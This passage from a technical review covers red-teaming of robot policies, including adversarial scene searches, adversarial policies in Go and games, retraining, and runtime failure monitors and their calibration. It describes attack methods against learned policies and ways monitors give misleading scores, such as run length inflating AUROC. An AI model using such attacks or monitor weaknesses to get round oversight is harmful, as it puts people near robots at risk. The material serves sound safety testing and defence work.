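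The search found violations more often in more capable policies. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of the original tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but its violation rate is about 26 percentage points higher. This is probably because a policy that reliably follows its usual path will also reliably hit obstacles on that path. The weakness doesn't seem to be specific to one network. Scenes that the search had adjusted for OpenVLA, the weakest policy, triggered violations by π0.5 in 65.4% of single runs, slightly more often than scenes adjusted for π0.5 itself. The demonstrations presumably contained no hazards like these, so none of the policies would have learned to go around them.

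On real Franka robot arms, π0 and π0.5 had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, which they normally managed in over 90% of attempts. When the team laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, the robots picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. Ten trials per task are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but enough to show that the behaviour is not an artefact of the simulator. No people took part, but in a day room a resident's hand could be in the arm's usual path, and these results give no reason to expect the policy to go around it.

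A search can also vary the shape of an object. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small, plausible changes to a plug's shape that would make a robot fail to insert it. They 3D-printed the two shapes they found and ran 40 trials with each. The success rate fell from 90% with the normal plug to 22.5% with one shape and 55% with the other.

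### Editing the picture instead of the room

Building a simulation of a real room can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by editing images that the robot recorded at the start of ordinary runs. An image generator is used to add a person near the table, for example, or to turn the light blue, and a second model discards edits that don't match the request. The method then estimates how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy and predicts the success rate from that, without running the policy on the robot in the changed conditions.

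Inside the policy's network, each image becomes a list of numbers, φ(o). The strangeness of an edited image is its average distance from the k most similar training images, measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Majumdar and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, which was about 35%. The prediction is then

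predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold.

If 90 of 100 edited images were above it, the method would predict a success rate of 10%.

The predictions were compared with more than 500 real trials, covering two policies and twelve changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the changes was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 would be perfect. With about 20 real trials per change, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points even if the predictions were perfect. The 10-point error is therefore about as low as this test could show, while the 19-point error is clearly larger than chance would explain.

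Such predictions are useful because they can reveal weaknesses that people might overlook. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the height of the table by a few centimetres, their policy's success rate fell from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. The method had predicted that the table would matter much more, which one might not expect for a policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions.

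But the result about the person shows only whether the grasp succeeded, not whether the arm would have hit them. The method uses only the first image of each run, so it can't represent someone who walks past later. It also misses anything a camera can't see, such as a cup that is heavier than usual. It is less of a search than the others, because people choose the list of changes in advance and the method ranks them.

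### Running a policy inside a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind, tests policies in a world generated entirely as video. It uses a version of the video generator Veo 2 that the team trained further on robot recordings. The generator takes the current images from the robot's four cameras and the policy's planned movements, and produces what the cameras would show next. The policy computes its next movements from those images, and this repeats for eight seconds. Unlike an edited photograph, this captures how one action affects the next observation.

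The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and ran more than 1,600 real trials to check the video model's predictions. In ordinary scenes, the model ranked the eight versions accurately. The team also tested the best version under four kinds of change: a new background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy on the table, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, which is weak evidence on its own because it covers only four kinds of change. The ranking error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so when the model put two changes in the wrong order, their real success rates were typically close. The predicted success rates were too low throughout, so a developer can use the model to compare policies or conditions, but not to estimate real success rates.

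The team then looked for unsafe behaviour, using a language model to screen proposed scenes. The model kept scenes with a hazard, an ambiguous request, and a danger that depended on both the image and the instruction. In one scene, the robot heard "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team set up these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

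This result is impressive because looking for the first failure with real hands on the table would have been reckless. However, the study gives no count of how many predicted failures were false alarms or how many real failures the video missed. The model also has trouble with contact between small objects, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere. Eight seconds covers only about a quarter of the tea robot's handover. The team did not test whether generated people move as real people do when a robot approaches, which would matter most in a day room.

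### When the simulator is at fault

An optimiser that looks for failures will also find bugs in the simulator, because failures caused by bugs score just as well as those caused by real weaknesses in the policy. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, show how common such bugs can be. In one run, a policy correctly put a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine then wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and pushed the two apart. The can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step and flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

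Of this policy's 44 failures on five tasks with containers, 40 involved an artifact of this kind, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, sometimes failed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs instead of 89, and the artifacts disappeared. An adversarial search on the original engine would probably have flagged the policy as dangerous around baskets.

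One way to check whether the simulator caused a failure is to replay the run with exactly the same actions and change one physics setting. If the failure disappears, the simulator may have caused it. Reproducing the failure on hardware is stronger evidence that it is real, and Zhang and colleagues, Goel and colleagues and the Gemini Robotics team all did this for a few cases. Failures that don't appear in simulation are harder to catch, because nobody replays a run that went well. For example, if simulated visitors always step aside in time, the search will never find a collision with a visitor who doesn't.

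### What does a search establish?

A failure found by a search gives a lower bound on how bad the policy can be, just as a trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. One genuine case of the robot picking up a knife refutes the claim that it never does, however many earlier rollouts there were in which it didn't.

A search that finds no failures is far less informative than one that finds some, because the policy may be safe or the search may be poor. In Koren and Kochenderfer's simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing, some reinforcement learning methods found no failures when they had no hints such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian. A method that keeps returning to promising states and exploring from there did find failures in the same scenarios. A developer who had used only the weaker methods might have concluded that the car was safe. Lee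 and colleagues note that formal verification can prove the absence of failures in a model of a system, but that it has difficulty with large and complex systems, which is why people search for failures instead.

A developer can at least test the search by planting a weakness for it to find. For instance, they could train a copy of the tea robot's policy to freeze when somebody raises a tray, then see whether the search discovers this. If it doesn't, the fact that it found no weaknesses in the real policy means little. Discovering the planted weakness offers some reassurance, but only about similar weaknesses.

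### Weighing a failure by its likelihood

A developer who finds many failures has to decide which ones matter. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that knowing the most likely failure helps because every other failure is at most as likely. This limit applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability. A million different paths to a spill, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, add up to a chance of one in a thousand. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, which it usually can't guarantee.

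Importance sampling estimates the total instead. The tester deliberately oversamples dangerous situations and then gives each one less weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ w_i · f_i, with w_i = p(x_i) / q(x_i),

where f_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, p is how often the situation occurs in use, and q is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose 1% of visitors hurry, but the tester makes them half of 1,000 simulated encounters. A hurrying visitor then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other visitor a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot fails with 50 of the hurrying visitors and one of the others, the estimate is (50 · 0.02 + 1 · 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.3%. The single failure with an ordinary visitor contributes more than the other 50 combined.

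This can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot, so ordinary sampling needs some 2,800 rollouts to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines the same idea with a search that steers sampling towards critical regions to certify a failure probability. The test must still include every kind of situation that can cause a failure, because any kind it leaves out adds nothing to the estimated failure probability, however common it is in use.

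The estimate also depends on how accurate p is. If 5% of visitors hurry instead of 1%, the same test results imply a failure rate of about 0.7%, more than twice as high. An engineer can measure how often the wind gusts, but nobody has measured how often people in a day room reach across a robot's arm. A developer can decide to fix a robot that picks up knives without knowing that frequency, but needs it to claim that the robot will hurt somebody less than once in a million encounters.

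## Does training against known failures make a policy robust?

Once a search has found a failure, the obvious repair is to add it to the training data and retrain the policy. If the tea robot backs away whenever somebody waves a tray at it, its developer can simulate thousands of people waving trays and reward the robot for completing the handover anyway. This will probably work for trays, but when the developer repeats the search, they may find that the retrained robot backs away from a coat or a newspaper instead.

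### When must the loop end?

Let H again be the expected harm, now for a policy π that meets somebody who behaves in way h. Round k of an ideal repair loop has two steps:

search: h_k = arg max H(π_k, h)

retrain: π_{k+1} = arg min over π of max { H(π, h_1), …, H(π, h_k) }

The search finds the most harmful behaviour for the current policy and adds it to a list. Retraining then finds the policy with the best worst case against everything on the list. If the number of possible behaviours is finite, the search must eventually return one that is already on the list, and the loop ends. At that point, no behaviour off the list is worse for the current policy than those on it, and no other policy has a better worst case.

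In practice, a search can miss the worst behaviour, retraining is imperfect, and there are so many possible behaviours that the guarantee has little practical value. A developer who trains only against the latest adversary has no guarantee at all. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that plays rock will switch to scissors after training against paper, then to paper after training against rock, and so on forever.

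Training against known failures works well when the failures are the policy's own ordinary mistakes. In *I3L* (2026), a person takes over when a mobile robot goes wrong, and the policy trains on the corrections. On one task, four rounds of 25 episodes raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points more than a single batch of 100 did, and on two others by 10 points more. The rounds worked better because the later corrections dealt with mistakes that the updated policy still made. People had to intervene less in every round, and the final policies completed each of the eight tasks at least 90% of the time without help, though nobody was looking for new ways to make the robots fail.

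### The runner after retraining

Gleave and colleagues tried the repair on the humanoid runner that fell over when it saw a blocker lying on the ground. They fine-tuned the runner, continuing its training on new data. One copy trained only against this adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%, but that copy lost the ability to get past a normal blocker. Another copy faced either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each episode. It resisted the adversary about equally well but lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from about 48%.

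Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both copies. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. Judged by win rates alone, the repair gave no protection against an attacker who can repeat the attack.

But the new adversaries win in a different way. They lie on the ground and trip the runner, whereas the original runner fell without any contact. Gleave and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning seems to protect against confusion, and they consider it worth scaling up. This is a reasonable reading, although they did not mask the retrained runners' view to check how much of the effect comes from contact. Such protection would also be progress for a robot among people, because tripping a robot requires somebody within reach of it, and an engineer can anticipate that hazard much more easily than a fall caused by a strange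 posture across the room.

Peng and colleagues found a much larger drop in normal performance after retraining. On one StarCraft II map, their bystander adversaries had cut the victims' win rate to zero. Retraining against those adversaries raised it to 80%, but the win rate with no adversary present fell from 95% to 35%. The victims had apparently learned to play as if the adversaries were always there. On another map, a more elaborate defence called PATROL, which is designed to balance resisting attacks with doing the task, gave the victim an 82% win rate under attack. That rate dropped to 38% when Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained them.

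### Training beside somebody who goes everywhere

A developer can try to cover the whole range of behaviour from the start instead of repairing failures one at a time. Lim and Soh did this with the box-carrying robot that froze because of a human across the road. In the original training, the human had stayed mostly in one area. In a follow-up experiment, the human walked in a random direction for 5 to 15 steps before picking another, which covered much more of the accessible space. Robots trained beside this human no longer froze, and they earned a mean return between 5.27 and 5.60 against every adversary, about the same as with a harmless human.

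This is the most encouraging result on repair, because the training human knew nothing about the attack. But Lim and Soh do not make clear whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots or reused the old adversaries. If they reused them, the experiment shows only that the new robots resist old attacks, as the fine-tuned runner also did.

The human's position in this world is two numbers. Dividing the range of each into ten parts gives 100 cells, and 800,000 training steps are enough to visit each cell thousands of times. A humanoid opponent's joints take 24 numbers to describe, so the same division gives 10^24 cells. Even 1,360 million timesteps, the longest training of any of the humanoid victims, would reach at most about one cell in 700 trillion. This exaggerates the problem, since a body cannot get into most of those positions and a network can generalise between similar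 ones. But a person's behaviour is a sequence of positions, which makes the space larger still. Lim and Soh say that such coverage may be infeasible in more complex settings.

Training may only need to cover kinds of behaviour rather than positions. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained policies against a population of opponents, each learning to beat them. In Laser Tag, a simple grid game, a population of 80 nearly doubled the training an attacker needed to outperform the victim. The defence took about 80 times as much computation as self-play, and attackers that kept training still outperformed the victim on average. In Simple Push, a simpler game, two opponents gave as much protection as sixteen.

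Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many high-level strategies a game has, and only loosely on the size of its state space, though they leave the question open. If they are right, a developer might need to simulate dozens of kinds of visitor to a day room, rather than 10^24.

The Simple Push results also suggest an easier repair, which is to remove inputs that a policy has no use for. Attacks in that game failed until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages. The messages had no effect on the game, so a perfect player would ignore them. Developers could have removed the human from the box-carrying robot's observations, since it didn't need them to do its job, but the tea robot has to see the people around it.

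### Nine rounds of repair in Go

Repeated defence has been tested longest in Go. In the best-known attack on the program KataGo, the adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. From December 2022, KataGo's training included games that started from positions of this kind. These made up 0.08% of all games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94% of games even without looking ahead, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

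Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. They also ran their own repair loop for nine rounds, in which the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Each victim quickly learned to beat the previous round's adversary in more than 95% of games. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, to check whether the network design was to blame.

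The table shows how often new adversaries won. "Visits" measures how much a program searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
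| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, continuing the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more, but did not prevent them. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim.

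Most of the new attacks also closely resembled earlier ones. Every adversary in the nine rounds used a ring, and the rings differed in size and position in ways that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, also classed the separately trained attack and the one on the transformer as versions of the same weakness. People can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring, but the network seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common. If the same happens with the tea robot, the developer will train it on trays, then coats, then newspapers, and it will never learn that a waved object is no reason to back away.

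Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. It cut what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24% on 24 games of the original ring attack. This suggests that the right architecture can help a network recognise rings. But those games are a fixed set, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that any fixed attack is easy to defend against.

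### What carries over from Go to robots?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy case. The programs are far better than any human, an opponent can make only legal moves, and robustness does not conflict with perfect play. A robot in a day room has none of these advantages, so the results in Go are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few rounds of retraining will protect a robot against a determined attacker.

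These results are much weaker evidence about people who mean no harm. The separately trained adversary took 500 days of GPU time to win 60% of its games at a modest level of search, and no visitor will put in that kind of effort. If visitors have a fairly stable set of habits, those habits resemble a fixed attack, which retraining handles well. Teenagers who experiment with trays fall in between, because they adapt to the robot but can try only a few things per visit.

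In cooperative tasks, unlike in Go, an adversary can hurt the victim just by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested adversaries in a game where the players collect coins. An ordinary adversary collected none, which reduced every victim's reward to zero, and training against such partners failed. The paper instead proposes a "rational" adversary, which is not allowed to sabotage itself just to hurt the victim. This adversary still reduced one policy's reward from 240 to 4.6, which showed that the policy had a real weakness. A developer of the tea robot would similarly want to exclude simulated residents who never take the cup and keep those who take it in an unusual way.

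Work on language models provides some evidence that repeatedly finding failures and training against them can steadily improve robustness. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that when attackers and defenders trained together on a large scale, the defenders' robustness in separate tests rose almost continuously. The attackers tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, but training them against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied. Robot developers could do the same, but simulating a handover takes far more compute than running a text prompt.

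### Does a robust robot have to be a worse one?

Early results on robots suggested that adversarial training did more harm than good. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) found that training vision-based controllers to withstand small changes in their input introduced new kinds of error and made them perform worse in the real world. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested newer methods on driving, navigation and gesture recognition, and found that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

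A more recent experiment avoided this loss by attacking less often. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained walking and dancing policies for the Unitree G1. Their adversary is a network that, during simulated training, distorts the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its chosen actions and the torques in its joints. It maximises

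E[Σ R_t] − λ Σ b_t,

where R_t rewards it for making the robot tilt, lurch or fall, b_t is 1 if it attacks at step t and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of each attack. It therefore learns to save its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable, such as the first step onto a staircase. Training alternates between the adversary and the robot.

When the adversary attacked at every step instead, the robot became over-cautious. When trained with stronger attacks, it performed worse in undisturbed simulation than a robot trained with random disturbances. The robot trained with selective attacks followed speed commands slightly better than the one trained with random disturbances, even when nothing disturbed it. But the attack penalty λ has to be set correctly. The whole-body policy improved as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then got worse at higher values because attacks became too rare for it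 to learn much from them.

In physical trials across five kinds of terrain, the robot trained with selective attacks succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the one trained with random disturbances. On stairs, the success rate was 85% rather than 45%. This difference is too large to be chance, and hardware results like these are rare in work on adversarial training. But the disturbances represent noisy sensors and worn motors, not other people. A humanoid that keeps its footing on gravel might still fall over when somebody lies down in front of it. In simulation, the policies trained with selective attacks succeeded in 95.7% of runs under such attacks, while those trained with random disturbances never succeeded. The experiments do not include the harder test used in Go, which trains a new adversary against the finished policy.

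A defence can also carry over from one task to another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, adversarially trained VLAs on some tasks, combined the resulting weight changes, and added them to policies for other tasks. Average success on a real arm under printed adversarial patterns rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. Developers therefore don't have to repeat adversarial training for every task, although the arm still failed in more than half of trials.

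### Teaching a policy which successes were safe

The repairs so far require an adversary. Fan and colleagues instead used their safety scores to improve π0.5, which nearly always succeeded at a set of LIBERO tasks but often broke a safety requirement on the way. They ran it 1,600 times and collected 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with the same starting arrangement, in which one rollout was safe and the other was not. Then they trained the policy with a form of direct preference optimisation, which in its standard version minimises

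−ln σ( β [ ln(π(τ⁺)/π_0(τ⁺)) − ln(π(τ⁻)/π_0(τ⁻)) ] ).

Here τ⁺ is the safe rollout, τ⁻ the unsafe one, π_0 the original policy, σ the logistic function, and β a constant. The loss falls as the new policy makes the safe rollout more likely and the unsafe one less likely, relative to the original policy.

In 200 test rollouts from new starting arrangements, the share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, so unsafe rollouts became almost 40% less common. The success rate fell only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. This is a good result for such a small data set. The success check could not have provided this training signal, because both rollouts in each pair had succeeded.

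The method works only if the policy already does the task safely some of the time. There would be no pairs to learn from in the kitchen task where every successful rollout of every policy broke a requirement. People also don't factor into the labels, so this training doesn't teach the policy to be more careful around a resident. The test sampled ordinary situations, so we don't know whether a search for hazards would find fewer after training than before.

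### Test results for a policy that no longer exists

Test results apply only to the version tested, so retraining the tea robot to ignore trays would void any previous count of injury-free handovers. A small repair can also damage behavior that worked before. The runner that trained only against the adversary, for example, lost its ability to get past a normal blocker.

The developer can rerun the old tests in simulation, but success in the scenes used for retraining is weak evidence that the policy is robust. It is better to hold some failures back from training and test on those. If the search found 100 failures and the developer trained on 80, the other 20 would test whether the repair generalises. Even if the robot passed all 20, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than about 14% of similar scenes. The scenes would also reflect the old policy's weaknesses,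 so the developer would need a new search to find the new policy's weaknesses.

It therefore makes sense to finish the repairs before collecting the main evidence, so that the evidence comes from the final version. But if the final test reveals a failure, the developer must either accept it or retrain the policy and collect that evidence again from the start. This gives developers an incentive to leave small failures unrepaired.

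Some failures can be fixed with a hand-written rule outside the network. Another attack on KataGo involved passes, and the researchers could patch that exploit by hand. Such a rule leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it can't make the policy forget anything. But it does change what the robot does, and therefore what it observes next, so the robot still needs to be tested with the rule in place.

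## Can a monitor detect a coming failure while the robot is moving?

However thoroughly a developer tests and repairs the tea robot, a resident will eventually do something that no test included. A runtime monitor is a program that scores how likely the policy is to be failing while the robot operates. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, ideally before the cup tips. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes monitoring as a compromise that scales well to complex policies but gives weaker guarantees than checks made before deployment.

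Let τ_t be everything the robot has observed and done up to step t, s(τ_t) the monitor's score, and δ the threshold. The detection time is then

T_δ = min { t : s(τ_t) > δ },

or infinity if the score never passes δ. A low threshold gives early alarms, many of them false. A high one gives fewer alarms, and they come later.

If the developer can define an error in advance, the score may not need to be learned. For example, a sensor can measure the cup's tilt, and 15 degrees would be a usable threshold. Research on learned policies mostly concerns failures that nobody has described beforehand, such as an arm reaching for the wrong object or stopping for no reason.

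### Input, activations and output

A monitor can check the policy's input to see whether the scene is new. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a monitor called FIPER that does this with random network distillation. The developer takes a network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. Because the second network learns to match the first only on familiar scenes, the gap between their outputs measures how new a scene is. A new scene does not always cause a failure, so FIPER combines this score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next actions.

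A monitor can also read the policy's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on activations from successful and failed runs to output the likelihood that the task will fail. FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns only from successful runs and treats departures from them as warnings. It can use either camera images or activations.

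Finally, a monitor can check the policy's output. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. STAC, part of the Sentinel monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), measures how much the planned movements change from one plan to the next. If one plan takes the arm to the left of a visitor and the next takes it to the right, the score rises. STAC can't detect a policy that keeps making the same mistake. The box-carrying robot that froze, for example, would probably have passed, since its plan was always to stay put. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress.

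### Estimating how much of the task is left

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a very simple monitor that uses activations to estimate how much of the task remains, then compares this with how much should remain by that point.

They start from successful demonstrations. In a demonstration that lasts T steps, the share of the task remaining at step t is

ζ_t = 1 − t/T,

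which falls from 1 to 0. They feed the observations to the VLA, record the activations z_t at one layer, and use linear regression to find the weights w and the constant b for which

ζ̂_t = w · z_t + b

comes closest to ζ_t. Nobody knows in advance how long a new run will take, so they use μ, the average length of the successful ones. The monitor's score is

s_t = ζ̂_t − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose a successful handover takes 30 seconds on average, so half of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the robot is still looking for the resident's hand at that point and the probe estimates that 80% of the task remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which Bhardwaj and colleagues do not count against it.

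The probe has about 2,000 parameters. It takes only 0.026 milliseconds to run because the VLA already computes the activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks through the policy π0.5 and fitted the probe to the resulting activations. On successful runs, its estimates explained 83% of the variation in progress. A probe on the vision-language model underlying π0.5 explained 69%, so training on robot actions seems to make progress easier to read from the activations.

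A resident who takes 20 seconds to reach for the cup would put the tea robot behind schedule even though nothing is wrong, a difficulty that these tasks do not present.

### How do the methods compare?

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the main methods on 600 simulated runs and 120 runs of a real robot arm. Half the runs in each set were failures. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The simulation columns use each run's peak score, while the last column uses the scores at individual moments.

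| Monitor | What it reads | Simulation, all tasks in training | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, novelty part | Input | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Input | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | Activations | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SAFE, without memory | Activations | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, with memory | Activations | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
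| Progress probe | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| FIPER, uncertainty part | Output | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| STAC | Output | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The three novelty scores drop by between 0.21 and 0.27 on unseen tasks in simulation. This makes sense because every scene in a new task is unfamiliar, including those where the robot is doing well. SAFE's score hardly drops in simulation, but it was trained on 300 failed runs as well as successful ones. On the real arm, its score is close to chance.

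The progress probe's 0.81 on the real arm is the best result in that column, but it rests on only 20 runs per task. For tasks included in training, the paper reports an average of 0.78 on the real arm, but its figures for the six tasks average 0.72. One of those tasks, pouring coffee beans without spilling any, is fairly similar to serving tea. The probe scored 0.26 on it, which is worse than guessing, but scored 0.84 on the same task after training only on others. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the activations may hardly change when a few beans spill, but this would not explain the 0.84.

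Other comparisons rank the monitors differently. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that novelty scores tend to do worse on unseen tasks. One score's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes it classifies correctly, fell from 67% to 51%. But STAC did better than guessing in most of the paper's tests.

Park and colleagues also improved on SAFE, which treats every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did nothing wrong for the first 20 seconds. Their method trains the monitor to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, and the monitor learns during training which step should score highest. On a real robot arm handling cubes in unseen tasks, this raised balanced accuracy from 80% to 91%.

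### Failed runs last longer

In most simulated benchmarks, a successful run ends when the robot reaches the goal, while a failed one continues until time runs out. A monitor that only measures elapsed time can therefore appear to detect failures very well. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures 28, and step count alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. When only the first five planning steps of every run were compared, four real detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63. *RESCUE* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 0.979 to 0.637, for a monitor that counts the steps since the robot last made progress.

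The progress probe may also benefit from this, because its formula includes elapsed time. Even if the probe always gave the same estimate c, the score would be c − 1 + t/μ, which rises at every step, so the longest runs would have the highest peaks. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not correct for length, so we can't tell how much of the 0.91 comes from the activations. Their moment-by-moment figure for the same runs is lower, at 0.79, but may also be inflated, because the moments after a failure tend to come late in a run.

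A timer works well for detecting that a robot is stuck, but it gives no early warning, and it would miss a failure that causes no delay, such as dropping a cup while staying on schedule.

### Choosing a threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past successes. The developer collects n successful runs, notes the peak score of each and sorts the peaks from smallest to largest. If α is the share of false alarms the developer will accept, the threshold is the peak in position

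k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak.

If the robot completes one more successful run under the same conditions, the peak from that run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it is above the 95th smallest of the old peaks, which puts it in one of the top five places. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

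The rule needs a minimum amount of data. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a 5% target, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. With 18 runs, even the largest peak would be too low to guarantee 5%. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs the developer might have collected, so a threshold from one particular set of 99 runs could easily have a true false-alarm rate of 2% or 9%.

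Conformal calibration bounds only the rate of false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers could also meet a 5% bound on false alarms, but it would detect only about 5% of failures. The developer has to measure detection separately, with real or simulated failures.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, test a monitor that tracks which objects a VLA's attention falls on and compares the sequence with that of a successful run. In simulation, it stopped 87% to 100% of the failed runs of four policies, and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. Because data were scarce, they used the same successful runs for several calibration steps, and they acknowledge that the formal bound therefore doesn't hold. When they used separate runs for each step so that it did, detection for one policy fell from 87% to 76%. In most of the failures the monitor didn't detect, the policy attended to the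 right object but the gripper missed it.

### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

The 5% bound also depends on the new runs resembling the calibration runs. If the developer calibrates the tea robot with staff, who take the cup promptly, good handovers to slower residents may score above the threshold. The false-alarm rate could then be 30%, and the developer could not tell this from the bound.

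People make this assumption harder to satisfy because they respond to the robot. If the robot starts to drive more cautiously, the people around it will move differently, so data collected before the change will describe them less accurately. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) tries to account for this by alternating between planning the robot's path and recalibrating its predictions of how people will move, given that path. The method has so far run only in simulation.

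Updating the policy can also break a monitor, especially one that reads activations. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms and switched the task or the policy version with no signal to the monitor. They cut every run to the length of the shortest one for that task, so that the monitor could not use a run's length to predict failure. A frozen monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on its original task and 0.54 after a switch.

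In their alternative, someone records after each run whether the task succeeded, and the monitor refits its last layer to the outcomes so far. The threshold changes only after successes, by the same kind of rule that Yao and colleagues used to adjust the circles around pedestrians. With a target of 10% false alarms, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. After 1,000 successes, this keeps the overall false-alarm rate within about two percentage points of the target even if conditions keep changing, but it doesn't guarantee the rate in any particular week. After a switch, the updates raised the AUROC to 0.66. This is a clear improvement, but the monitor still scores the success as more likely to fail in about a third of comparisons between a failure and a success.

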